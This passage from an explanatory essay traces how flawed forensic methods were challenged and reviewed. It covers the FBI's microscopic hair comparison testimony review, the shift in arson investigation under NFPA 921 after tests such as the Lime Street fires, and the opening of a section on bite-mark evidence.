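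Reviewers spent four years searching more than 2,200 files and obtained 232 transcripts. They marked testimony as inappropriate if the examiner tied a bullet to one box, otherwise exaggerated what a match meant, or failed to mention the large number of other bullets that would also match. By those criteria, 150 of the 232 testimonies (65%) were inappropriate. LeBeau presented the results in 2013, nine years after the Council's report. The FBI had used the test in fewer than 500 trials, so the reviewers probably read about half of the testimony or more.

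### What a hair examiner can tell

Hair comparison was used on a far larger scale. Examiners used it occasionally in the nineteenth century and widely from the 1970s, according to *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023), a study for the National Registry of Exonerations. The examiner collects about fifty hairs from one part of a suspect's body and compares them under a microscope with a hair from the crime scene, looking at more than twenty features. If nothing important differs, the examiner reports that the hairs are "consistent".

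Hairs from a single head vary, so the examiner needs a sample of fifty. By some accounts, the crime-scene hair need not match any one of them on every feature, as long as its features fall within the sample's range. When that range is wider, hairs from more other people would also fall within it.

Nobody knows how many people have hair that would match a given sample, so an examiner could properly say only that the suspect belonged to a group of possible donors "of unknown size". In the 1970s Barry Gaudette, a Canadian researcher, tried to estimate the odds of a chance match. Among 366,630 pairs of head hairs from different people, he found nine indistinguishable pairs, or about 1 in 40,700. Allowing for several distinct hairs in each known sample, he put the odds at about 1 in 4,500. Other researchers criticised his methods, but juries heard the figure anyway. In 1983 an Oklahoma analyst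 told jurors at Calvin Lee Scott's rape trial that the odds of two people's hairs looking alike were 1 in 4,500 for head hair and 1 in 800 for pubic hair. There was almost no other evidence against Scott, and DNA testing cleared him twenty years later.

Proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples whose true source the organisers know, should have been a warning. In *Williamson v. Reynolds* (1995), a federal judge in Oklahoma described a national programme of the 1970s in which most police laboratories got four out of five hair samples wrong. Later results were better, with error rates under 8% in a 1995 test. But volunteers who know they are being tested, and who have good samples and no detective waiting for the answer, work under easier conditions than examiners do in casework.

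### Checking the microscope against DNA

By the late 1990s the FBI could check its examiners' hair comparisons in real cases by testing mitochondrial DNA from the hair shafts. This DNA cannot identify one person, because maternal relatives and some unrelated people share it. But if it clearly differs between two hairs, they came from different people.

Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, reviewed 170 hair examinations on evidence submitted to the FBI Laboratory between 1996 and 2000. Examiners had associated a crime-scene hair with a known person in 80 of them, and mitochondrial DNA ruled that person out in nine, or 11%. The true share of wrong matches may be a little higher, because the DNA test can't detect a false match between two people with the same mitochondrial DNA.

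The FBI's 11% is the share of matches that were wrong, not the chance that an innocent suspect would match. That share depends on both the accuracy of microscopic comparison and how often the police had the right person to begin with. Suppose examiners always match the true donor and wrongly match three in ten other people. If 90 of 100 suspects really left the hair, the examiners make 93 matches, of which three are wrong, or about 3%. If only 50 of the suspects left the hair, they make 65 matches, of which 15 are wrong, or 23%.

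Houck and Budowle took the results as evidence that microscopy was useful, especially together with DNA. Defenders of the method compare it to blood typing. A suspect and a bloodstain can both be type A, and if DNA later shows that the blood came from someone else, the typing was still correct. This is a fair defence of an examiner's observation that two hairs look alike, but that observation would have helped jurors only if someone had told them how common the hair's features were, as a blood expert could have done for type A.

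The study also showed why the FBI could stop relying on the microscope alone. Another 66 hairs, which had been unsuitable for microscopic comparison or had given inconclusive results, yielded usable DNA. Rowe (2001) had already urged in *Current Status of Microscopical Hair Comparisons* that DNA testing confirm every microscopic match.

Mitochondrial testing of hair had become routine at the FBI by 2000, before Houck and Budowle published, but the FBI kept using microscopes. A Justice Department background paper describes microscopy as a first step that can exclude a person but "cannot be a basis for personal identification". Examiners then assess any associated hair for DNA testing. Trace-evidence examiners similarly argue in ASTEE's *Hair Analysis* that DNA identifies a donor but doesn't show how the hair got there. A microscope can show, for instance, whether a hair fell out or was pulled.

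Outside the FBI the change was less complete. In 2015 some jurisdictions still used microscopic comparison where they found DNA testing too slow or expensive. In May 2024 a North Carolina laboratory still had a written procedure that covered hair comparison, *Technical Procedure for Microscopic Hair Analysis* (2024).

### Thirty years of warnings about wording

Specialists had long agreed that a hair could not identify one person. Gaudette took that position in 1976. The FBI restricted its own hair manual, *Microscopy of Hairs* (Hicks, 1977), to law enforcement personnel. In June 1985 it hosted an international symposium at Quantico, Virginia, where its senior examiners accepted that they could no longer claim unique identification. Peter DeForest, a forensic scientist, complained there that some experts wrote cautious reports and then told juries that, among thousands of hairs, they had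 never seen two from different people that looked alike. A committee at the symposium proposed standard wording, but the FBI did not adopt it or any other formal guidance.

Someone complained in 1991 that an FBI examiner had called a hair a "perfect match", and managers advised against the phrase. In 1995, at the televised murder trial of O. J. Simpson, another FBI examiner tried to use the word "match". The judge barred it, and the head of the FBI's hair unit told examiners to stop using it.

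A series of exonerations in Washington, D.C., finally forced a wider review. Donald Gates went to prison in 1982 on the testimony of a paid informant and an FBI examiner who called Gates's hairs "microscopically indistinguishable" from those on the victim. DNA testing cleared him in 2009. Kirk Odom and Santae Tribble were exonerated in 2012. According to Mental Floss, an FBI analyst at Tribble's 1980 trial matched one hair from a mask to him "in all microscopic characteristics", and the prosecutor put the odds against its being someone else's at ten million to one. Mitochondrial DNA testing proved the match wrong. The three cases involved three different examiners, so it was hard to blame the errors on one person.

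### How the FBI reviewed its hair testimony

In July 2012 the FBI, the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers agreed to review old hair cases together. In November they agreed on what the science could support and which kinds of statement went beyond it. After trying the criteria on twelve transcripts, the FBI wrote its instructions for reviewers in May 2013.

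The reviewers began with every case in which the FBI had compared hairs, a total of 23,557 by the June 2018 count. They kept those in which an examiner had linked a hair to someone in a way that helped the prosecution, a conviction followed, nobody had done DNA testing, and the FBI had issued its report before 2000. That left about 3,000 cases in 2015 and 3,499 by 2018.

A reviewer marked testimony as erroneous if the examiner did any of the following:

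- claimed or implied that the hair came from one person and nobody else
- attached a probability to the match, or called such matches rare, without data to support it
- cited his or her own casework, such as thousands of hairs examined without confusing two people, as evidence that the match was right

The last of these can sound like honest experience, but examiners compared hairs within a case and hardly ever compared every hair in the files with every other, so they had little chance to notice two strangers whose hairs looked alike.

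On April 20, 2015, the four organisations released their first results in NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). The FBI had reviewed about 500 cases. In 268 of them an examiner had testified against a defendant at trial, and reviewers found erroneous statements in 257, or 96%. At least 35 of these defendants had been sentenced to death, and 33 of their cases contained errors. Nine of the defendants had been executed, and five had died of other causes on death row.

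Of the 28 examiners, 26 made flawed statements in testimony or reports. The organisations gave this figure in the headline and text of their release, and wrote separately that all but two of the 28 had made such statements. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015) has the same number. The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, an article in the NACDL's magazine, gives 26 of 27, which is almost certainly a slip because its first footnote cites the release with 28.

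### What the 96% figure measures

The FBI counted trials in which an expert exaggerated, not wrong matches or wrongful convictions. An overstated match counted as an error even if the match was correct and the defendant was guilty. Reviewers marked a transcript for a single bad statement, even if the examiner gave a careful caveat elsewhere. By 2018 they had found more than 2,000 errors in 450 transcripts, an average of more than four each.

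Testimony that met the FBI's criteria could also be wrong. In the Central Park jogger case, a hair expert told jurors that hairs found on Kevin Richardson, who was innocent, "could have" come from the victim, wording the criteria would allow. An FBI unit chief later said the hairs weren't suitable for comparison at all.

Cole and colleagues tried to measure how much the wording mattered. They found 125 people cleared since 1989 whose convictions rested partly on hair comparison. FBI examiners worked on 19 of these cases, and state or local examiners on the rest. In 99 of the state and local cases, an expert linked hairs to someone, and Cole and colleagues judged the wording erroneous in only 39% of them. In the other 61%, juries heard cautious phrases of the sort the FBI now recommends, such as "consistent with", and still convicted an innocent person.

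The 39% figure is probably too low, because the researchers lacked complete transcripts for most cases and may have missed bad statements. But the Texas Forensic Science Commission, which had full transcripts and used similar criteria, found errors in 25 of 58 state and local testimonies, or 43%. State examiners seem to have been more careful than the FBI's, but careful wording did not protect defendants. The Justice Department has since adopted mostly rules about wording, which do not fix that problem.

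In the same data, cleared defendants' cases with a clear hair result included 117 in which experts had linked hairs and 49 in which they had excluded the defendant, so 70% of these results wrongly pointed towards guilt. The rate for all innocent suspects must be lower, because the data include only people whom juries convicted, and an innocent suspect whose hair didn't match was more likely to go free.

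### The root-cause report

The FBI commissioned ABS Group, a consultancy, to find out how this had happened. Its 2018 report attributed the failure mainly to weak leadership and overconfidence among laboratory managers. It also found that examiners had no explicit criteria for what they could say and had made too little use of the 1985 symposium's proceedings, which were available to them. Two former heads of the hair unit said in hindsight that nobody had trained them to answer a juror's obvious question about how often different people's hairs look the same.

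The consultants also updated the count. Reviewers had now found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts, or 93%, but in only half of the 1,729 laboratory reports they read from cases where they had no transcript. ABS Group did not explain the gap. Reports were short and followed templates, while testimony ran longer and gave examiners more chances to make errors. Cole and colleagues think the most likely cause is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. In Emerson Stevens's case, an examiner wrote only that a hair "could have originated" from the victim, then told the jury that it had "a unique pattern".

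That would fit DeForest's 1985 complaint, but nobody has compared reports and testimony from the same cases. The reports may come largely from cases that ended in guilty pleas, where the other evidence was often stronger and an examiner had less reason to exaggerate. Outside researchers cannot check this because the FBI has released neither the transcripts nor the names of the cases.

### State reviews and exonerations

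The FBI had given two-week courses to several hundred state and local examiners over 25 years, using some of the same flawed language. In 2015 it encouraged states to audit their own cases. Cole and colleagues could identify 17 states with some form of review by the end of 2023, and none had published results. Texas shared its data with them. The state's commission began with 813 cases and found 360 in which a hair match had counted against a defendant who was convicted. It expected to get transcripts for only 79 of these, and in the end it could assess 58.

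Twenty-seven people convicted partly on hair comparison were cleared between April 2015 and mid-2023. The FBI review probably helped, since the yearly number rose after 2015 and began to fall after 2018, but the researchers did not establish how many of the 27 were released because of it. DNA testing played a part in 102 of the 125 exonerations since 1989, so it has helped prisoners more than any finding about overstated testimony. Old hairs are still useful for DNA testing. Focal News' *Dallas Man Released After 33 Years* (2026) reports that Jesse Eldridge left a Dallas jail on bond on December 4, 2026, after 33 years, because DNA tests showed that hairs under the victim's fingernails came from two other people. Texas's highest criminal court has not yet ruled on his innocence.

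### The dates, and why looking back took longer

The FBI has neither announced the end of the hair review nor published a final report. In May 2026, the Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* overview still gave the 2018 figure, 93% of 484 transcripts, as the latest.

| Event | Bullet-lead analysis | Microscopic hair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | National Research Council report, February 2004 | Houck and Budowle's test, 2002; National Academies report, February 2009 |
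| Agency stops | FBI suspends it in February 2004 and ends it in September 2005 | FBI makes DNA testing routine by 2000 but keeps the microscope as a first step |
| Professional standard changes | No other laboratory used the method | Agreed limits, November 2012; Justice Department wording rules for its own examiners, August 2018 |
| Courts exclude or limit | New Jersey appeal court, early 2005 | Simpson trial judge bars "match", 1995; no general exclusion |
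| Old cases reviewed | Begun November 2007, results presented 2013 | Begun July 2012, partial results 2015 and 2018, no announced end |
| Legal route to relief | None from the FBI's review | Justice Department drops time-limit objections in federal cases, April 2015 |

The FBI ended bullet-lead analysis nearly nineteen months after the Council's report. For hair, the delay depends heavily on the start date. The FBI moved to DNA before the first published comparison appeared in 2002, but about fifteen years after its own senior examiners had accepted that hairs could not identify anyone.

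The FBI could stop using either method easily and without anyone's permission. It used bullet-lead analysis in perhaps a hundred cases a year, and there was no outside profession to defend it. Hair examiners had a better method to switch to.

The hair review had to cover more than nine times as many cases as the bullet-lead review. The FBI's files held laboratory reports, but the testimony was in court transcripts that the FBI did not have. Many were at least thirty years old, and The Champion called obtaining them a major obstacle. By June 2018, six years after the review began, more than a thousand of the selected cases had no reviewed document. Four organisations with different interests had to agree on what counted as an error, then find defendants and their lawyers. According to *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony* (2015), notices were going to defendants and prosecutors in 46 states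 and Washington, D.C.

The Justice Department already knew how slow such work could be. In 1996 it created a task force to follow up cases involving 13 FBI examiners, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2014) was still assessing the task force's work eighteen years later.

The FBI could act quickly when a case had a deadline, but most cases had none. Mississippi had scheduled Willie Manning's execution for May 7, 2013. On May 4 the FBI wrote that its examiner had been wrong to testify that a hair from the victims' car came from a Black person, and Manning won a stay four hours before he was due to die.

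Being notified did not free anyone either. In September 2015 the government told John Ausby, who was serving a life sentence for murder, that the hair testimony at his trial had been false and misleading and that the government should have known this at the time (*United States v. Ausby*). He had to litigate until 2019, when a federal appeal court ruled in his favour. The Justice Department had promised not to object that challenges in federal cases like his came too late. But FBI examiners gave most of their hair testimony in state courts, where each state decides whether to hear such claims. Oregon has since passed a law that names both hair comparison and bullet-lead analysis.

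## Arson investigation: how a written standard displaced old beliefs about fire

The FBI could end bullet-lead analysis by itself because its laboratory did all of it. No single agency controlled arson investigation. Fire marshals, detectives, local fire departments, ATF agents and private investigators working for insurers all decide whether someone set a fire on purpose, and most of them learned how from older colleagues. Their mistakes can also be worse than a wrong hair match, which points to the wrong person for a real crime, because an arson investigator's opinion may be the only evidence that a crime occurred.

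Change came mainly through a guide called NFPA 921. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes fire-safety codes, first published it in 1992.

### How a room burns

A fire in a room usually starts with one object. Hot gas and smoke rise from it and spread across the ceiling, forming a layer that thickens downwards and radiates heat onto everything below. Flashover is the point at which the carpet, furniture and other exposed surfaces catch fire almost together. *Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior* (Carman, 2008) gives the usual threshold as a gas temperature of about 600°C, by which point the floor is receiving roughly twenty times the heat of midday sun.

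Before flashover, a fire grows by reaching more fuel, so the worst damage tends to be around whatever burned first. After flashover, the room holds more fuel gas than the air can burn. Oxygen falls close to zero in much of the room, and flames continue only where the gas meets fresh air, often near an open door or a broken window. Engineers call this ventilation-controlled burning. The deepest charring may then be across the room from where the fire began.

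Because heat rises, investigators used to assume that a badly charred floor must have had burning liquid on it, and they called irregular, puddle-shaped marks "pour patterns". But after flashover, heat from the gas layer above chars the floor unevenly and leaves similar shapes. Investigators also took finely cracked window glass as a sign of an unnaturally fast fire, though hot glass cracks the same way when water from a hose cools it suddenly. Concrete can flake and pit, or "spall", when moisture trapped inside it expands, and any sufficiently hot fire can cause that. OSAC's *Strengthening Fire and Explosion Investigation in the United States* (2021) lists all these signs among those with little value for deciding what caused a fire.

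The speed of some fires also misled investigators. Polyurethane sofas can take a room to flashover in under five minutes without gasoline, while older cotton and wood furniture burned far less fiercely.

In 1977, researchers working on a Justice Department grant warned that seven widely used burn signs had "received little or no scientific testing". They recommended experiments, followed by a handbook based on the results. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, published a handbook in 1980, but nobody had done the experiments, and it repeated most of the old beliefs.

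### The Lime Street fires

The test that unsettled fire investigators came from prosecutors trying to strengthen a murder case. In October 1990, a house on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, burned down, killing two women and four children. Gerald Lewis, the estranged husband of one of the women, escaped with his small son. He had once threatened to burn the house down, and police found gasoline in a bleach bottle in the car where he had been sleeping. Investigators saw pour patterns in the hallway and concluded that the fire had spread too fast to be an accident. Lewis said it had started on the sofa and engulfed the house within about five minutes. Folio Weekly's *Nightmare On Lime Street* (2010) describes the case in detail.

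The prosecutors, who planned to seek the death penalty, hired a fire scientist named John Lentini and borrowed another, John DeHaan, from California's justice department. DeHaan noticed that the house next door was nearly identical. The team refitted it with new drywall and similar carpet, and bought a sofa of the same model. When a firefighter held a small flame to the sofa, everyone expected it to smoulder and go out, but four minutes later the room burst into flames, which spread up the stairs.

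Afterwards the floor had the kind of trail marks that investigators treated as proof of arson, although nobody had poured anything on it. The team repaired the house, spread gasoline on the floors and lit a second fire. The second fire took about a minute longer than the first to move through the room and up the stairs.

In March 1991 the prosecutors dropped the charges. Their case against Lewis relied on a rule that only poured fuel leaves such marks and burns so fast. One fire set to imitate an accident did both, which was enough to refute that rule. Two fires in one house couldn't prove Lewis innocent, and the prosecutors did not say that they had.

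### Where did it start?

An investigator has to find where a fire began before working out what started it. An investigator who gets the origin wrong will usually get the cause wrong too, because they will be looking in the wrong place.

In 2005 a team from ATF tested whether fire investigators could tell where a fire had started. At a training seminar in Las Vegas, the team built two 12-by-14-foot rooms with the same furniture and an open doorway in the same position. They lit a fire in a different place in each room and let it burn for about two minutes after flashover. Fifty-three investigators attending the seminar then walked through and wrote down the quadrant where they thought each fire had started. Three of the 53 (5.7%) chose the right quadrant in the first room, and a different three did so in the second.

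If 53 people guessed independently, about 13 would be right about each room, and three or fewer would be right only about once in 4,000 attempts. The investigators did worse than chance because many looked for the lowest burning and the deepest char, and in these rooms the airflow had determined where that damage was.

The exercise was harder than real work in some ways, because the students had only a brief look, could not move debris and had no witnesses to interview. Some also had little experience. But ATF instructors told Carman that fewer than 10% of students had found the origin in a similar exercise at a federal training centre since the early 1990s, though nobody there kept written records.

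*A Model for Confronting Fire Investigation Errors* (Lentini, 2020) describes a larger version of the experiment, which ATF ran in Oklahoma City in 2007. When the fire burned for 30 seconds after flashover, 84% of the investigators correctly chose the quadrant where it started. At 70 seconds, 69% of those who gave an answer were right, and at three minutes only 25% were, the same as guessing. Few real fires are put out that quickly. *The Evolution of Fire Investigation and Its Impact on Arson Cases* (Lentini, 2012) points out that the best big-city fire departments may take three minutes just to arrive. As of 2020, Lentini wrote, no experiment had shown that investigators could reliably find the origin of a fire that burned for more than three minutes after flashover.

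Lentini is the main historian of this argument and also a party to it. He testifies against arson findings for a living, spent twenty years on the committee that writes NFPA 921, and co-wrote the OSAC document. But the ATF agents who designed the 2005 test published the same figures, so the test results don't depend on his opinion.

### A profession that did not want to be a science

In its guide, the NFPA committee told investigators to use the scientific method by forming hypotheses about where and how a fire started and testing each against the evidence. The guide also challenged many of the old signs of arson. A companion standard, NFPA 1033, sets out what an investigator needs to know. Its first edition, in 1987, required a high-school diploma and a commitment to keep up with the field.

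Many investigators objected. Engineers had argued since the mid-1980s that a fully burning room could leave puddle-shaped marks even if no liquid had been used, and sceptics called this "the flashover defense". The largest professional body, the International Association of Arson Investigators (IAAI), took the dispute to a federal appeal court.

In July 1992 Jeanelle Benfield came home in Sarasota, Florida, and found clothes burning on the dining-room table. Her insurer claimed arson and sued to cancel the policy in *Michigan Millers v. Benfield*. Its investigator had thirty years' experience, but he had run no tests and taken no samples, and he could not explain how he had ruled out the chandelier above the table as the cause. He told the jury that someone had poured lamp oil on the clothes, then admitted he didn't know whether the bottle it supposedly came from had ever held any. In 1996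 the judge told the jury to disregard his testimony and ruled for Benfield.

The insurer appealed, and in 1997 the IAAI filed a brief supporting it, arguing that fire investigation was "less scientific" than the work *Daubert* covered and that judges should not apply the test strictly. In 1998 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, rejected that argument and upheld the exclusion. But it reopened the case because a firefighter had also called the fire deliberate, based on his experience. Some lawyers then advised investigators to avoid the word "science" in court. That advice stopped being useful about a year later, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Kumho Tire* that judges must screen every kind of expert.

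Even then, NFPA received more than a hundred comments objecting to the scientific method in the next edition of the guide, many of which proposed a "systematic approach" instead. The committee kept the scientific method but added that a hypothesis could be tested by reasoning as well as by experiment, so that investigators would not think they had to rebuild a house and burn it again. Some investigators took this as permission to rely on experience as before, and the 2004 edition explained testing by reasoning in more detail.

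In 2000 the IAAI's leaders endorsed the forthcoming edition of NFPA 921, and the Justice Department published advice that called the guide a benchmark for anyone claiming expertise in fire causes. A smaller association of investigators had supported the guide since 1992. The IAAI took eight years to endorse it, and did so only after the Supreme Court had removed its best legal argument.

### What judges did with the guide

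Hewitt's *Milestones in the Evolution of Standards for Fire Investigators and Litigation* counts more than 135 American court decisions that mentioned NFPA 921 by 2010, and about 200 by 2012. Most of these decisions came from challenges to an expert's reliability. Her table wrongly dates *Weisgram v. Marley*, one of the best-known fire cases, to 1994. The fire happened on December 30, 1993, the Eighth Circuit ruled in 1999, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000. Hewitt and McKenna (2017) give the correct dates in *A Perfect Storm Brewing for Fire Investigators in Court*.

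*Weisgram* shows that the new scrutiny could also defeat a claim that a fire was an accident. A family blamed a baseboard heater for a fatal fire. One of their experts blamed the heater because every other cause had supposedly been ruled out. The Eighth Circuit held that the jury should not have heard the family's experts on the cause of the fire, and it threw out the award. The Supreme Court agreed that an appeals court could end the case that way.

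Courts sometimes cite NFPA 921 without requiring experts to follow it. In 2012 the Eighth Circuit held that an expert who claims to use the guide must apply it reliably, but that other methods may be reliable too. In a New York federal case the same year, the judge saw no need to check two experts' work against the guide because both said they had not followed it.

People accused of arson gained much less from the guide than companies did. OSAC concluded that the guide had changed civil litigation far faster than criminal cases, and Hewitt and McKenna saw the same pattern in the *Daubert* test's effect on fire investigators. Insurers and manufacturers can usually afford an expert, while many criminal defendants can't. In 2002 a Utah appeal court allowed testimony that a dog had smelled accelerant, without the laboratory confirmation the guide called for. In 2006 the Eleventh Circuit, which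 had upheld the exclusion of testimony against Benfield, affirmed an arson conviction in which the prosecution's experts had relied on elimination. West Virginia's highest court went further in 2016, treating fire testimony as technical knowledge that does not have to pass *Daubert*.

Weldon Wayne Carr's case was an exception to the usual delay. A Georgia jury convicted him of setting the 1993 fire that killed his wife, after prosecutors told jurors that a dog had alerted twelve times in the house. Two laboratories had tested all twelve samples and found no accelerant. In 1996, in response to the case, NFPA's committee made an emergency amendment rejecting alerts that laboratory tests had not confirmed. The Georgia Supreme Court noted the change the next year when it overturned the conviction.

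### Inferring arson by elimination

Investigators call the reasoning in *Weisgram* "negative corpus". In an arson case, the investigator picks the spot where the fire began, looks there for an accidental cause, finds none, and concludes that somebody lit the fire and took the match or lighter away.

Elimination is a normal part of science, but it works only if the list of possible causes is complete and the investigator is looking in the right place. After flashover, the second condition often fails. An investigator who picks the wrong quadrant will probably find no faulty wire or heater there, and then treat that absence as proof of a crime. The theory that someone set the fire is also impossible to test, since the absence of a lighter counts as support for it.

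In the 2011 edition of NFPA 921, the committee rejected the practice of identifying an ignition source only by ruling out the others. Investigators could still rule causes out, but they needed evidence for any source they named. If no evidence supports any cause, investigators should classify the cause as "undetermined".

Joseph Awe benefited from the change. Fire damaged his Wisconsin pub in September 2006, and investigators for the state and his insurer jointly found no accidental cause at the spot they had chosen as the fire's origin. An electrical panel across the room had its cover off and showed clear signs of malfunction. A jury convicted him in 2007. After the guide changed, the trial judge treated the revision as new evidence and ordered a new trial. The prosecution conceded that it could not prove arson without the process of elimination, and Awe went free. In his ruling, the judge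 blamed the state investigators' training rather than the investigators themselves.

### Willis, Willingham and Lee

Two men spent years on Texas's death row because investigators, relying on the old beliefs about fire, read burn marks as proof of arson. Ernest Ray Willis was convicted in 1987 over a house fire that killed two women. Cameron Todd Willingham was convicted in 1992, the year the first edition of NFPA 921 came out, over a fire that killed his three daughters.

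In 2003 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Willingham's case, and Texas executed him in February 2004. That August a federal judge granted Willis a new trial because prosecutors had withheld evidence and his lawyers had defended him badly. The new prosecutor reexamined the fire evidence and declined to retry him, and Willis left death row after 17 years. The judge's reasons were unrelated to fire science, but the ruling led to a review of the fire evidence, which Willingham's appeals never did.

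A Pennsylvania jury convicted Han Tak Lee in 1990 of murdering his daughter, who had died the year before in a fire at a religious camp. A federal judge threw out the conviction in 2014, after the fire science behind it had been discredited, and Lee was freed after 24 years in prison. Prosecutors appealed and lost in 2015. By then the fire investigation guide NFPA 921 had existed for 23 years, but its publication alone had not reopened his case.

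### Texas reviews its own cases

In 2006 the Innocence Project complained to the new Texas Forensic Science Commission about the Willis and Willingham investigations. It was the first complaint the commission accepted. After two years of delay the commission hired Craig Beyler, a fire scientist, who reported in 2009 that neither investigation met the standard of care in the 1992 edition of NFPA 921. He called some of the testimony "hardly consistent with a scientific mindset". That edition was written five years after Willis's trial, so Beyler's finding in that case is better evidence about whether the verdict was sound than about whether the investigator was careless by the norms of his day.

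The commission published its own report in April 2011, with 17 recommendations. It wanted investigators to adopt national standards, judges to hold a hearing on reliability in every arson case, and the state to review old cases. Chris Connealy, who became State Fire Marshal in June 2012, accepted all of them. He looked for another state's review to copy and found none.

Connealy set up a panel of fire scientists, engineers, lawyers, a chemist and a pathologist. According to OSAC, the panel spent three days every quarter with the state's investigators, beginning with classes and then reviewing closed cases one by one with the investigators present. State investigators now had to complete at least 80 hours of training a year. Local departments could also bring cases from 2015, but the first, from Laredo, arrived only in February 2017. Panel members noticed that newer reports were considerably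 better than older ones, which is encouraging, though they had also taught the investigators.

Reviewing a case before trial would do more good, because the defendant has not yet gone to prison. Texas had not found a way to do this by 2021. Prosecutors may be reluctant to ask for a review, because they would have to tell the defence about any doubts the panel raised. Maryland was trying to build a system for reviewing cases before charges are filed.

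The figures in the table start from the Lime Street test. Starting from the 1977 warning would add 14 years to each, but in 1977 the researchers said only that the signs were untested.

| Milestone | What happened | Years after the 1991 test |
|---|---|---|
| Agency stops | No single agency could end the old practices, and some investigators still use them | At least 35 |
| Professional standard changes | First edition of NFPA 921, 1992; IAAI endorsement, 2000 | 1; 9 |
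| Courts exclude or limit | Benfield trial ruling, 1996; Georgia rejects unconfirmed dog alerts, 1997 | 5; 6 |
| Old cases reviewed | Texas, after June 2012; no national review | About 21 |
| Legal route to relief | Texas law on discredited science, 2013 | 22 |

### Why investigators now call fewer fires arson

Investigators have been calling fewer fires arson, as we would expect if they had learned from all this. Lentini's 2012 article collects the figures. The national share of fires classified as arson fell from about 15% in 1999 to about 6% in 2008. Arson fires in Texas fell by 60% between 1997 and 2007. In Massachusetts, the share dropped from more than 20% in 1984 to less than 2% in 2008.

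Part of the fall in the arson count comes from a change in how fires were classified. The federal reporting system once had a category for "incendiary or suspicious" fires, but it dropped "suspicious" at the urging of NFPA's committee. Fires that had merely looked odd then disappeared from the arson count without any investigator changing his mind. The committee wanted the change because suspicion is a poor basis for a finding, so the new category was itself partly a result of learning.

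Arson may also have become rarer. The Massachusetts fire marshal credited fire education and successful prosecutions for the decline. But the state's total number of fires rose over the period. If arson really fell from 20% of fires to 2%, and nobody relabelled anything, other kinds of fires must have risen by more than a fifth. That is possible over 24 years, but relabelling is at least as likely.

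Lentini doubts that many older investigators changed their ways. He thinks they retired and were replaced by people who had known about NFPA 921 from the start. Telling which happened would require data on how the same investigators classified fires from year to year, and none of these studies has it. Later national figures are weak evidence against retirement as the main cause. Retirements continued after 2008, so if they explained most of the decline, the share of fires classed as deliberate should probably have kept falling. In 2018 investigators classed about 25,500 of 387,000 home fires as deliberate, or 6.6%, but this figure covers only homes and may not be comparable.

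The fall in the arson count therefore can't show how quickly investigators learned, because the change in categories and any real drop in arson would also have reduced it. Tests of whether investigators can find a fire's origin are better evidence, and in those tests many still got the origin wrong a decade after the guide's first edition.

### Practice and training since 2020

Free online courses now teach what ATF learned from its test rooms, but investigators do not have to take them. FSRI, a fire-safety research institute, has designed experiments to map oxygen and temperature in a room after flashover. Certification is voluntary, and OSAC cites studies that found no demonstrable improvement from the current requirements. By the end of 2020, only four fire investigation agencies in the country had been accredited, and three universities offered degrees in the subject. NFPA 1033 now lists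 16 technical topics that investigators must know beyond high-school level, but its 2022 edition still requires only a high-school diploma. OSAC's fire subcommittee, which wanted to make a science degree the entry requirement, closed in the October 2025 reorganisation.

Lawyers have found that some fire investigators don't know basic science. Lentini reprints testimony from a Tennessee death-penalty case in which an investigator could not say what a watt is. In a Washington, D.C., arson trial, a city fire marshal did not know the chemical symbol for hydrogen. The judge told him, "If you don't know H2O, you will not be rendering opinion testimony", and later acquitted the defendant.

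Laboratory tests are meant to provide the proof that burn patterns can't. A chemist heats fire debris in a can, traps the vapour on charcoal and separates its compounds to look for those typical of gasoline. But many modern floors and fabrics are made from petroleum and release some of the same compounds when they burn, so the chemist also needs a clean sample of the floor or fabric for comparison.

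The Intercept's *Smoke and Errors* (2025) describes a Florida prosecution that depended on such tests. Michelle Taylor's 11-year-old son died when their house in St. Augustine burned in October 2018, and prosecutors charged her with murder, claiming she wanted the insurance money. The state fire laboratory reported gasoline in a dozen samples. It also reported gasoline in the sample meant to be a clean comparison, unused flooring from boxes in the garage. The lead investigator attributed that result to soot. A private laboratory working for Taylor's insurer found no gasoline.

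The state laboratory had lost its accreditation after a 2016 review in which more than half of 26 gasoline findings did not hold up. In Taylor's case, Lentini, two directors of other laboratories and two ATF chemists concluded that the evidence did not support a finding of gasoline, and in January 2025 the state's analyst withdrew four positive results. Prosecutors kept the charges and asked the judge to keep the lost accreditation from the jury. Taylor had long refused to discuss a plea, but by March 2025 she was considering one, with a trial set for June and a mandatory life sentence if convicted.

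## Bite marks: why judges kept admitting a method that scientists had rejected

Opposing lawyers could quote a written guide against fire investigators, but bite-mark comparison had no comparable outside guide. No government laboratory ran it either, so no agency could end it as the FBI ended bullet-lead analysis. A small group of dentists, nine of them certified in Texas in 2016, does the work one case at a time. That left it mostly to judges to stop the practice.

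### What the examiner claims

Forensic dentists spend much of their time identifying bodies from dental records, a method few people dispute. In a bite-mark case, the dentist photographs an injury, makes moulds of a suspect's teeth and compares the two. To say that the suspect made the mark, the dentist has to assume that everyone's front teeth are different and that skin records the differences well enough for the dentist to read them later. Even if both assumptions held, the dentist would still need to know how many other people's teeth would fit the same mark. The 2009 National Academies committee found no established science on that.

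Bite mark analysis also depends on the injury being a bite. After a child's murder in Mississippi in 1992, a dentist named Michael West said that 19 marks on her body came "indeed and without a doubt" from the teeth of Kennedy Brewer, her mother's boyfriend. Brewer spent 15 years in prison. Searchers had found the girl in a creek, and crawfish had probably made the marks, according to *Why Bite Mark Evidence Should Never Be Used in Criminal Trials*, an Innocence Project article (Selby, 2020).

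### What the tests found

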